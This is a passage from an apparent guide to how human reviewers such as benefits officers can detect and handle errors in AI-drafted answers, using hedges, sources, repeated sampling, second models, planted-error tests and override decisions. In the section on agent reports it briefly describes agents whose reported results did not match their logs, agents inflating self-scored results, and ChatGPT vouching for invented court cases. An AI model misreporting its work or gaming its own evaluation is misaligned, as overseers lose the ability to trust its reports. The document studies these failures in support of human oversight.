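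Because the hedges were placed at random, they couldn't show which answers were wrong. They may have worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. However, they were about equally accurate on both, so the hedges may have made them more careful in general.

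Hedges show readers which answers are doubtful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with data from their second set of experiments, in which participants saw low, medium or high confidence wording regardless of how confident the model was. They kept only the responses for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

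In this selection, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than with ordinary explanations. Readers were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. Nobody in these experiments received a full set of matched explanations, so the result is a promising simulation rather than a direct test.

Matched wording helped participants judge the AI better, but it didn't make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate, because they didn't know enough to correct the model. Across these experiments, when participants replaced the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A reviewer who recognises a doubtful answer therefore still needs a way to find the right one.

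Asking a model to sound cautious can also introduce mistakes. In one example, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When asked to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence also doesn't warn readers when the model is confident but wrong, so the housing draft could still begin "I am sure" even if the third person has left.

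Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 to answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and express their confidence. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used, so their hedges were almost useless as signs of error.

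The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages: French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an answer, in English or the other language, and chose whether to rely on it. They relied on strongly worded openings 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese.

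Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedges gave less protection because the same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. The study showed people only the opening words of each answer, which probably made the wording matter more than it would in a full draft. An office that works in several languages would still need to test its hedges in each one.

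In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied uncertainty cues in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate people to verify an answer, and they report positive effects on user experience.

People who verified answers using the AI's own explanations reported less trust and reliance than people who checked information sources, but found the process smoother. Their lower trust doesn't show that they caught more errors. Finding that a source supports an answer is a good reason to trust the answer more, whereas an explanation comes from the same system and can't confirm the answer independently.

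### Why general warnings do little

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears beside every answer, so it can't show which ones are wrong. If 10 of 100 drafts are wrong and all 100 carry the notice, a draft with the notice still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. At most, the notice can make officers more suspicious of every draft, but it didn't make the medical students mentioned earlier more suspicious.

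Blanchard and colleagues also review an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people used AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI. Blanchard and colleagues add that an organisation may undermine its disclaimer by advertising the tool as reliable.

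Source links have worked better than general warnings, and Blanchard and colleagues attribute this to links making answers take less effort to check. A general warning doesn't make an error quicker to find. However, the evidence comes from separate experiments with different tasks and participants, so it doesn't show how much better a link would work than a warning in the same office.

### Surface features compared

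In the table, "untested" means that none of the experiments above varied the feature on its own.

| Feature | Effect on trust | Value as evidence of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Probably raises it, but untested | Little, because wrong answers can be just as fluent |
| Length | Raises it | None found |
| Precise detail | Untested | Untested, but exact claims are easier to check |
| Explanation | Raises it for right and wrong answers | Little, unless the reader finds a contradiction or an unsupported assumption |
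| Contradiction | Lowers it, but most readers still follow the answer | Strong in principle, but the reader experiment had only three examples |
| Source link, unopened | Can raise it | Little |
| Source link, opened | Depends on what the source contains | Good for the claims it covers, if the source is reliable |
| Hedge or confidence label | Doubt lowers it for right and wrong answers | Depends on whether that system hedges more when it is wrong |
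| General warning | Weak and mixed | None, because it appears beside every answer |

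## Testing a doubtful answer

Suppose the officer doubts the housing draft because nothing in it shows that the third person still lives in the flat. The officer could telephone the landlord or ask the chatbot whether it is sure. A test is useful only if it would probably give a different result when the draft is wrong. The landlord may know if someone has moved out, but the chatbot has only the year-old application form, so it is likely to answer "three people" whether or not the third person has left.

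A test is independent of an answer if it doesn't share the mistake the answer might contain. The table runs roughly from the most independent tests to the least:

| Test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited source | An invented source, or a real one that doesn't support the claim | A mistake in the source, or a fact in a record the draft doesn't cite |
| Recompute | Wrong arithmetic, units or dates | A wrong figure at the start, or the wrong rule |
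| Consult an authoritative record | An outdated limit or a wrong income | Anything the record doesn't cover or hasn't caught up with |
| Ask a qualified person | A misapplied rule, or a question nobody asked | Facts that the person doesn't know either |
| Ask another model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes both models make, and facts missing from the file |
| Ask the same model again | Answers that vary by chance | Mistakes the model makes every time |

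The officer doesn't have to start with the first test. If the doubt is about who lives in the flat, the cited form will only show the same three names, and redoing the sum won't help. A record of residents or a call to the applicant could settle it. How long to spend on the test depends on the likely error rate and the harm a missed error would do.

Each test also has to stay independent of the draft. A recalculation should start from the payslip, because starting from the draft's figures would repeat any copying mistake. A colleague should get the file and the question before seeing the draft, or it may influence the second opinion.

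### Opening the source

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in a federal court in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that didn't exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court. Anyone who had looked up the volume and page number in the citation would have found part of a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

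The lawyer used the weakest test in the table when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had produced. In June 2023 he fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Opening a source therefore means getting it from somewhere other than the model, such as a court database.

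Newer models still cite law unreliably when they can't look it up. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest either were the wrong provision or didn't exist.

Searching for a cited title can show that a source was invented, but the reviewer also has to read the relevant passage to catch a real source that is about something else. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, warns of summary drift, in which a model finds the right papers but makes their findings sound more consistent or conclusive than they are. For literature reviews, it suggests checking the 20 to 30 percent of citations that support the main argument and spot-checking the rest. For a benefits decision,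 the equivalent is to open the source of every fact that could reverse the result.

### Asking the same model several times

Asking the original question several times in separate conversations and comparing the answers is a better test than asking the model whether it is sure. If the model is guessing, its answers may differ.

Semantic entropy measures how much an AI's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the differences, because "the household is eligible" and "yes, they qualify" mean the same thing. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the method, software collects several answers to the question and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Three people live there" implies "more than one person lives there", but the reverse isn't true, so those answers go in different groups.

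The share of answers in each group serves as its probability, p, and the entropy is:

H = −Σ p ln p

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose the officer asks ten times whether the household is eligible. Six answers mean "yes", three mean "no" and one means "the file doesn't show". The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

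The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0 (ln 1), when they all have the same meaning, to about 2.30 (ln 10), when each has a different meaning.

An entropy of 0 means only that the model keeps giving the same answer. If the third person has moved out but the form still lists three names, the model will probably say "eligible" all ten times, and the entropy will be 0 even though the household isn't eligible. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times also scores 0.

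In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced the method to detect what they called confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities, and declining to answer the uncertain questions raised overall accuracy. The method was not meant to catch every error, and *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that the original paper treats confidently wrong answers as a separate problem.

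Recent tests suggest that asking a question again often fails to expose a hallucinated answer. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinated answers that kept the same meaning every time ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99 percent on financial summaries. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, was 0 for all of these. Token probabilities still gave some warning on six of the seven datasets, but they overlapped heavily with those for sound answers.

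The training that turns a model into an assistant may be part of the cause. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 before this training and 0.51, almost the same as chance, after it. The researchers also took questions that the trained models had confidently answered wrong and repeated each one ten times. The identical invented name or fact came back for 68.4 percent of the errors.

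*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models and examined runs of consecutive unsupported claims in long answers. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for the later claims in a run than for the first, although there were nearly four times as many later claims. So if one sentence in a draft turns out to be invented, the sentences that build on it need checking even if the model repeats them consistently.

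Citations may be the worst case. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that its entropy signal was inverted for questions about citations and concludes that checking citations requires an outside lookup.

### How much agreement is worth

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often the answers a model repeats are right. For a course assignment, 53 graduate students asked models from the GPT-4.1 family difficult questions, repeating each question 50 times. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. A model is counted as wrong on a question when its most common answer is wrong. The last column gives approximate values calculated from Ding's figures.

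| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% of answers agreed | Wrong when fewer agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% | about 65% |

For GPT-4.1, the larger model, strong agreement lowered the chance of error by only 4 percentage points. Its answers agreed on 77 percent of the questions, far more than its accuracy justified. Disagreement was more informative, since all three versions were wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions where they disagreed.

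The questions were very hard, and a few may have had wrong answer keys, so an office shouldn't expect half of its consistent drafts to be wrong. The models are also old. In a smaller check of newer models on 48 questions, consistent answers were wrong 20 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. Consistency is therefore a better sign of a correct answer in some models than in others, and the more capable model in a family isn't necessarily the one where it is a better sign.

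Some of the agreement came from the order of the options, not the subject. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56 percent of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35 percent. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. An officer who asks a model again should therefore change the order of the documents or options to see whether the answer depends on it.

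### Asking another model

A second model will catch some mistakes that the first repeats when asked again, but it will catch fewer if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each judge 1,000 applications as eligible or not, and each is wrong on 100. Both will be wrong on about 10 of the same applications if their errors are independent, but on 50 if half of each model's errors are shared.

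| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 820 drafts, 10 wrong (1.2%) | 900 drafts, 50 wrong (5.6%) |
| Models disagree | 180 drafts, first model wrong on 90 | 100 drafts, first model wrong on 50 |

Disagreement is a strong reason to question a draft in both columns, because half of the drafts with a disagreement are wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the errors are mostly independent.

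Different AI models' errors are often not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. The two gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one collection of test results and 60 percent in another, at least about double the baseline rates. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models. An office that picks the best available model for a second opinion may therefore get one that shares more of the first model's mistakes.

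A model from a different developer can repeat the first model's mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, looking at questions that both GPT-4.1 and the Claude model got wrong. The two chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7. The first two results are well above chance, but the third might not be.

Taking a vote among many models doesn't solve the problem either. In the multiple-choice part of their test, Manrique and colleagues found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so the vote often discarded a correct answer.

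A second model is therefore more useful for raising objections than for voting. If one model out of 15 flags that the application form is a year old, the officer can check the date, and it doesn't matter that the other 14 didn't mention it. MIDAS suggests asking a model in a fresh session what might be wrong with an answer or missing from it.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers have measured how well models raise objections by planting known errors in scientific papers and asking AI systems to review them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. His first set of errors was too easy, so he made it harder, partly by deleting important text. Between March and June 2026, he tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, along with two commercial reviewing tools, on the papers.

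The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Asking different models helped a great deal, since the general models together caught 91 and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't tell whether the researchers reported only the results that suited them. Models have the same difficulty noticing facts missing from a case file, so adding more AI reviewers is a poor substitute for the officer's own list of necessary facts.

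Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may have been right, because the original papers had their own flaws, but nobody checked. The 11 systems in his results made 3,641 comments altogether, or about 364 per paper. Someone would have to read all of them, many presumably duplicates, to benefit from the combined score of 93. An AI judge decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak, the sole author, only spot-checked its decisions.

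A larger benchmark does measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency. Twelve AI systems reviewed both the altered papers and unaltered copies, and the researchers calculated the share of comments on the unaltered copies that were clearly false.

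One of the systems was Skepthical, the researchers' own tool. It retrieves and reads cited papers, checks numbers by running code, and checks some of the mathematics with algebra software. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7), a general agent that can run programs. The table also includes a test with a medium-length prompt.

| System and instructions | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | False comments, astrophysics | False comments, machine learning |
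|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, nearly 6,000 words | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, nearly 6,000 words | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

With the medium-length prompt, GPT-5.5 caught about as many errors as Skepthical, but a much larger share of its comments on unaltered papers were false. Litvak's results couldn't have shown this difference. Comments about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading general models and the agents built on them, 30 percent of these comments were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of general comments.

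Claude Code just read the astrophysics papers and replied when it was given one sentence of instructions. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers, which raised its detection rate for numerical errors from 42.2 to 91.1 percent. An office that wants figures recalculated should ask for that, not just for a review.

Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, so having access to them made no difference. Skepthical always downloaded them and caught 46.7 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other 11 systems in the main comparison caught more than 26.7 percent. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training had covered that literature better. A benefits case is more like the astrophysics test, since the applicant's payslip won't be in any model's training data.

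Skepthical and Claude Code also found largely different errors. On astrophysics citations and numbers, whether one caught an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did (a correlation of about 0.04). This is encouraging for anyone combining checks, but the two differ in both method and model, and the result doesn't show which difference matters.

The top scores in the two benchmarks are similar, but the tests differ. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only definite errors that a reader could locate, while Litvak also removed information. AI systems did most of the scoring in both, and Zubeldia and colleagues checked it against a person's judgement for only one paper. Because researchers planted the errors, neither benchmark shows how many ordinary mistakes these systems would catch. A review that raises no objections is therefore at most modest evidence that a draft is right.

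### How people say they check

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States in May 2025. In one open-ended question, they asked people whether they checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said "always". About 24 percent said they checked rarely or never.

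Only 25 percent mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, such as websites, search results or the links the AI had supplied. A few compared several AI tools. The question was open-ended, so others probably compared sources without mentioning it. Respondents also meant very different things by "checking". For some, it meant reading the answer through for grammar and tone.

Eleven percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That catches absurd answers but misses plausible ones, such as the housing draft or a made-up case with a proper volume and page number.

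These answers are also self-reported. People may have remembered the times they checked better than the times they didn't, or given the answer that sounded responsible. The survey didn't measure actual checking, and it can't show whether the checks found errors. When Kim and colleagues recorded behaviour in their experiment, most participants never opened a source. The 75 percent also leaves out the 613 people who gave no usable answer, some of whom weren't asked because they were unfamiliar with generative AI.

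Some respondents objected to checking at all. One wrote that checking "seems to defeat the purpose of AI" and asked for a quick and easy way to do it. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked being told that AI makes mistakes but responded well to advice to verify results, and some wanted to know exactly how. An instruction such as "open the payslip and compare the monthly total" would give them that detail.

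### Checking a report that work is finished

AI agents can change files, run programs and send messages, then write a summary of what they did. The summary is another AI answer, and it can be wrong even if every sentence in it is plausible. For example, a command may have failed without an error message, or a changed setting may have had no effect.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a US X-ray facility in which a scientist directed a team of agents running on Claude Code. The minimum distance between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then looked at a plot of the measurements and saw that they were still 0.05 mm apart. Another agent found the fault in the program and corrected it. The setting was correct, so rereading the agent's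 confirmation or even opening the settings wouldn't have revealed the problem, which was visible only in the measurements.

Luthra and colleagues also describe research on agents that write scientific papers. Luo and colleagues found that failures were often hard to detect from the finished paper alone but much easier to find with the code and the full record of the agent's actions. In a study by Kim and colleagues, most papers by leading agents reported results that didn't match the logs. Zhong and colleagues found that agents allowed to score their own work inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data.

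Suppose the income limit changes and the benefits office asks an agent to update 40 open cases. The officer can check each claim in its report against something the work should have changed:

| Claim in the report | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| "I updated the limit in all 40 cases" | The change log, to count the cases, and several of the files themselves |
| "Every decision now uses the new limit" | The result for a household whose income is between the old and new limits |
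| "All tests passed" | The tests themselves, rerun once with the old limit to see whether they fail |
| "I sent the letters" | The record of sent messages, and the text of some letters |

The second check matters because the screen might show the new limit while the calculation still uses the old one. A household below both limits would get the same decision either way, so testing one can't reveal the fault. The third check matters for a similar reason, because tests that also pass with the old limit can't show whether the change worked.

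## Deciding what to do with an answer still in doubt

A check doesn't always settle whether an answer is right. The landlord may not pick up the phone, or the only other record may be as old as the application form. The officer still has to do something with the draft, and there are six main choices:

| Choice | When it fits | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept with a recorded reservation | Waiting would do more harm than a mistake, and someone can correct the mistake later | Pay one month's benefit and ask for proof of income before the next payment |
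| Obtain a missing fact | The fact could reverse the decision, and someone can supply it | Ask who lives in the flat |
| Return the case | The request or the draft is too faulty to repair | Send back a draft that applies the rule for a different benefit |
| Refer it | Someone else knows more or can find out more | Ask a specialist whether a refund counts as income |
| Override | The officer has better grounds for another answer | Refuse the claim after confirming that the third person has left |
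| Delay | The evidence is on its way, and waiting does little harm | Wait three days for the employer's reply |

The US federal rules for SNAP, published online in the eCFR, show how an agency can combine these choices. An agency normally has 30 days to decide on an application. If evidence is missing, it must give the household at least 10 days to supply it before blaming the household for a delay. Households in urgent need, such as those with less than $150 in monthly income and no more than $100 in cash and savings, must receive benefits within seven days. The agency still confirms the applicant's identity, but it can postpone collecting other evidence it can't get in time. A mistake then usually costs a month or two of benefits, because the household has to supply the postponed evidence to keep receiving them.

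A delay can also be partly reversible. If the agency caused the delay and the household turns out to be eligible, it receives benefits back to the month it applied, but that payment comes too late for a family that has already missed its rent.

### Why doubt doesn't justify an override

When an officer overrides an AI draft, the new answer may also be wrong. The officer therefore needs to compare the AI's probability of error on this case with their own.

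Suppose the AI is right on 90 percent of cases and the officer, working alone, on 80 percent. Suppose also that each case has two possible answers and that the AI's errors are independent of the officer's. Out of 100 cases, they disagree on 26. The AI is right in 18 of those and the officer in 8, so an officer who overrode every draft they disagreed with would raise the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 20.

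The result changes when the officer has information the AI lacks. Suppose that in cases where the officer has spoken to the employer, the officer is right 95 percent of the time and the AI 60 percent. They disagree on 41 of every 100 such cases, and the officer is right in 38 of those 41.

A cue can therefore justify checking an answer without justifying overriding it. In the invented audit of stated confidence, 8 of the 20 drafts in the least confident group (40 percent) were wrong. An officer who reversed all 20 would have made 12 mistakes instead of 8. If there are more than two possible answers, such as different payment amounts, even when the AI's answer is wrong, the officer's replacement may be too.

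*Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a way to compare a person's chance of being right on a new case with the AI's. The method estimates the person's chance from how they would probably do on similar cases with known answers, giving more weight to the closest ones, and uses the AI's calibrated confidence for its chance. An office could more simply record how often each officer's overrides prove right on each kind of case.

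In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the same research, covers decisions made in one US city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of those to detain high-risk ones. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge didn't score worse just for being lenient. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' choices than under the algorithm's.

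The two groups of judges had similar experience but seemed to use different information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to facts the algorithm ignored, such as drug use and the ability to pay bail. The others gave more weight to demographic facts. They also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had committed a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The algorithm was a risk score, not a language model, but the same distinction applies to a benefits officer, who has reason to override a draft because of a call from the employer but not because of last week's fraud case.

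Other studies found that many overrides were mistakes. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors examining patients' gullets disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases, and reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion in about 5 percent. The AI was usually right in both studies, so people had more chances to reject good advice than bad.

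*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 assessments in which a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Doctors were right 95.9 percent of the time when they switched to the AI's diagnosis and 31.7 percent of the time when they rejected it. Professors who rejected it were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for junior residents, so expertise helped. The doctors chose which suggestions to reject, and those images may have been harder to diagnose. Because there were several possible diagnoses, the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases where the doctor was.

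### Referring a case

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 1,345 cases for an extra reading by senior staff. They recalled 55 patients, of whom 11 had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the flags after checking the patient's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not consider. About 90 percent of the extra readings took no longer than a routine one, so most referrals took little staff time.

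Readers may learn where they know more than the AI does. In a survey for *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable on cases with earlier images. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, deliberately gave an algorithm only a family's history and left current concerns to the workers. It suggests this division may have helped the workers and the algorithm do better together. By contrast, a colleague who has only the housing file can't tell the officer who lives in the flat.

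### What experts did with AI ratings they doubted

Dong and colleagues recorded whether people noticed AI errors and what they did next. Twelve experts with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, watched 12 teaching videos and rated each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pace. They then saw scores and reasons from an AI system based on Gemini 3 Flash, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own rating. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores had been deliberately changed for the study.

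The analysis used 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's real score. The researchers counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement with it 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors, 41 percent of the three-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors, which were the largest possible on the scale.

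Experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21 percent of the 312 for which they saw a planted AI error and 17 percent of the 960 for which they saw a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised bad AI scores without changing their own ratings.

For the planted errors, this was mostly sound independent judgement. The experts had already rated the videos without the AI, and an expert who thought the AI's score was wrong had no reason to move towards it. Of the ratings they revised after seeing a planted error, 17 percent moved towards the false score and away from the right one. That is only about 11 of the 312.

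The ratings that experts left unchanged when the AI was right are harder to judge. The AI's average error was 0.55 points, while the experts' was 0.87 before they saw its scores, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of ratings. The gap suggests that the experts should have moved towards the AI more often. But one researcher set the correct ratings after reading the AI's comments, which may have favoured the AI. Measured against the experts' consensus, the AI's average error was 0.85 and the median expert's was 0.87, so the experts had little reason to defer to the AI in general.

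The experts could still be wrong on a particular point. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An expert who kept the original rating would have kept a mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate, so some of the experts' ratings probably went unchanged out of stubbornness.

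A benefits officer who changes nothing signs the AI's answer, whereas an expert who changed nothing kept the rating they had made before seeing the AI's.

### Finishing the housing case

The officer has two doubts, about the household's size and its income. The payslip is in the applicant's name, so the wage still counts if the third person has left. That leaves four possibilities:

| | Income is $1,850 | Income is $2,150 |
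|---|---|---|
| Three people (limit $2,000) | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Two people (limit $1,600) | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The officer should first ask how many people live in the household. If there are two, both income figures exceed the $1,600 limit, so the claim fails and the officer doesn't need to explain the $300 difference. If there are three, the claim depends on which income figure is correct, because $1,850 is under the limit and $2,150 is over it.

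The officer checks household size first because it is easier to confirm, although an income of $2,150 would also end the claim whatever the household's size. Under the SNAP rules, an agency can confirm household size by calling someone outside the household, such as a landlord, but it should rely mainly on documents for income. The caller should avoid revealing that the household has applied for benefits.

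In general, the officer should start with the enquiry that takes the least time relative to its chance of settling the case. Suppose the call takes 5 minutes and has a 20 percent chance of showing that only two people live there. Explaining the $300 takes 30 minutes and has a 40 percent chance of putting the income over $2,000. The call takes 5/0.2, or 25 minutes for each case it settles, and the income enquiry takes 30/0.4, or 75 minutes. Starting with the call takes 5 + 0.8 × 30, or 29 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes the other way round.

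If the two facts are independent, these guesses give the household a 48 percent chance (0.8 × 0.6) of being eligible. Without making enquiries, the officer would be wrong about half the time whether they signed the draft or overrode it, so half an hour of enquiries is clearly worthwhile.

Suppose the landlord confirms that all three people live in the flat. The officer then asks the applicant about the $300, and the applicant sends a shop receipt for a returned table. The refund matches a deposit on the bank statement, and the remaining deposits come to $1,850. The household is eligible, so the officer accepts the draft's answer. Both doubts were reasonable, but the officer would have wrongly refused the claim by overriding the draft because of them.

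If the $300 had been wages from a second job, the officer would have had good grounds to override the draft. If the landlord had said that only two people lived there, the officer should still have asked the applicant before refusing the claim, because the SNAP rules require this when unverified information from someone else contradicts what a household has said.

### The note on the file

The same rules require enough detail in the file for a reviewer to judge whether the decision was reasonable and accurate. For the housing case, a short note is enough:

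The form listing three people in the household is a year old, and the draft uses only the payslip, which shows $1,850, although the bank statement shows $2,150. The landlord confirmed by phone on October 6 that all three people live there, and the applicant sent a receipt for a $300 refund that matches a deposit on the bank statement. The refund doesn't count as income, so the applicant's income is $1,850, which is below the current limit of $2,000 for three people. The applicant is therefore eligible, and the AI answer was accepted.

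An officer who accepts a draft with a reservation should also write down what evidence is still needed, who will check it and by when, because without this record a temporary payment can easily become permanent.

A considered decision can be hard to tell from an oversight if nobody wrote down the reason for it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 warnings that a language model gave clinicians. They rated about 92 percent of the warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of cases. The experts judged 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Some of those clinicians may have known something about the patient that they didn't write down.

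## Keeping reviewers able to notice errors

The note on the housing file shows how one officer reached one decision. The office also needs to know how many wrong drafts its officers sign, and ordinary work won't reveal this because officers don't record errors they miss. The office can find out directly by planting wrong drafts among the right ones and counting how many the officers question.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

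Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 drafts, and the office has deliberately put errors in 100 of them. The officer questions 60 of the wrong drafts and 90 of the 900 right ones, and so judges 870 drafts (60 + 810) correctly, or 87 percent. An officer who accepted all 1,000 unread would score 90 percent without catching any of the errors.

The person who reads nothing scores higher on overall accuracy because a false alarm counts as much as a missed error, and there are nine times as many right drafts to raise false alarms about. But if the officer checks all 150 questioned drafts and finds the right answer each time, 960 of the 1,000 decisions will be right. The number falls to 870 or fewer only if the officer overrides all 150 without checking. Using the figures in Lijo's example, each error caught saves 590 minutes, so the 90 false alarms would cancel the benefit only if they took more than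 six hours each.

A better measure separates the ability to tell wrong drafts from right ones from the readiness to object. Signal detection theory assumes that each draft arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer questions every draft above a certain level. Wrong drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

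d′ = z(share of wrong drafts questioned) − z(share of right drafts questioned)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A share of 50 percent gives 0, 60 percent gives 0.25 and 10 percent gives −1.28. The officer's d′ is therefore 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The results from Dong and colleagues' experts give a d′ of about 1.1.

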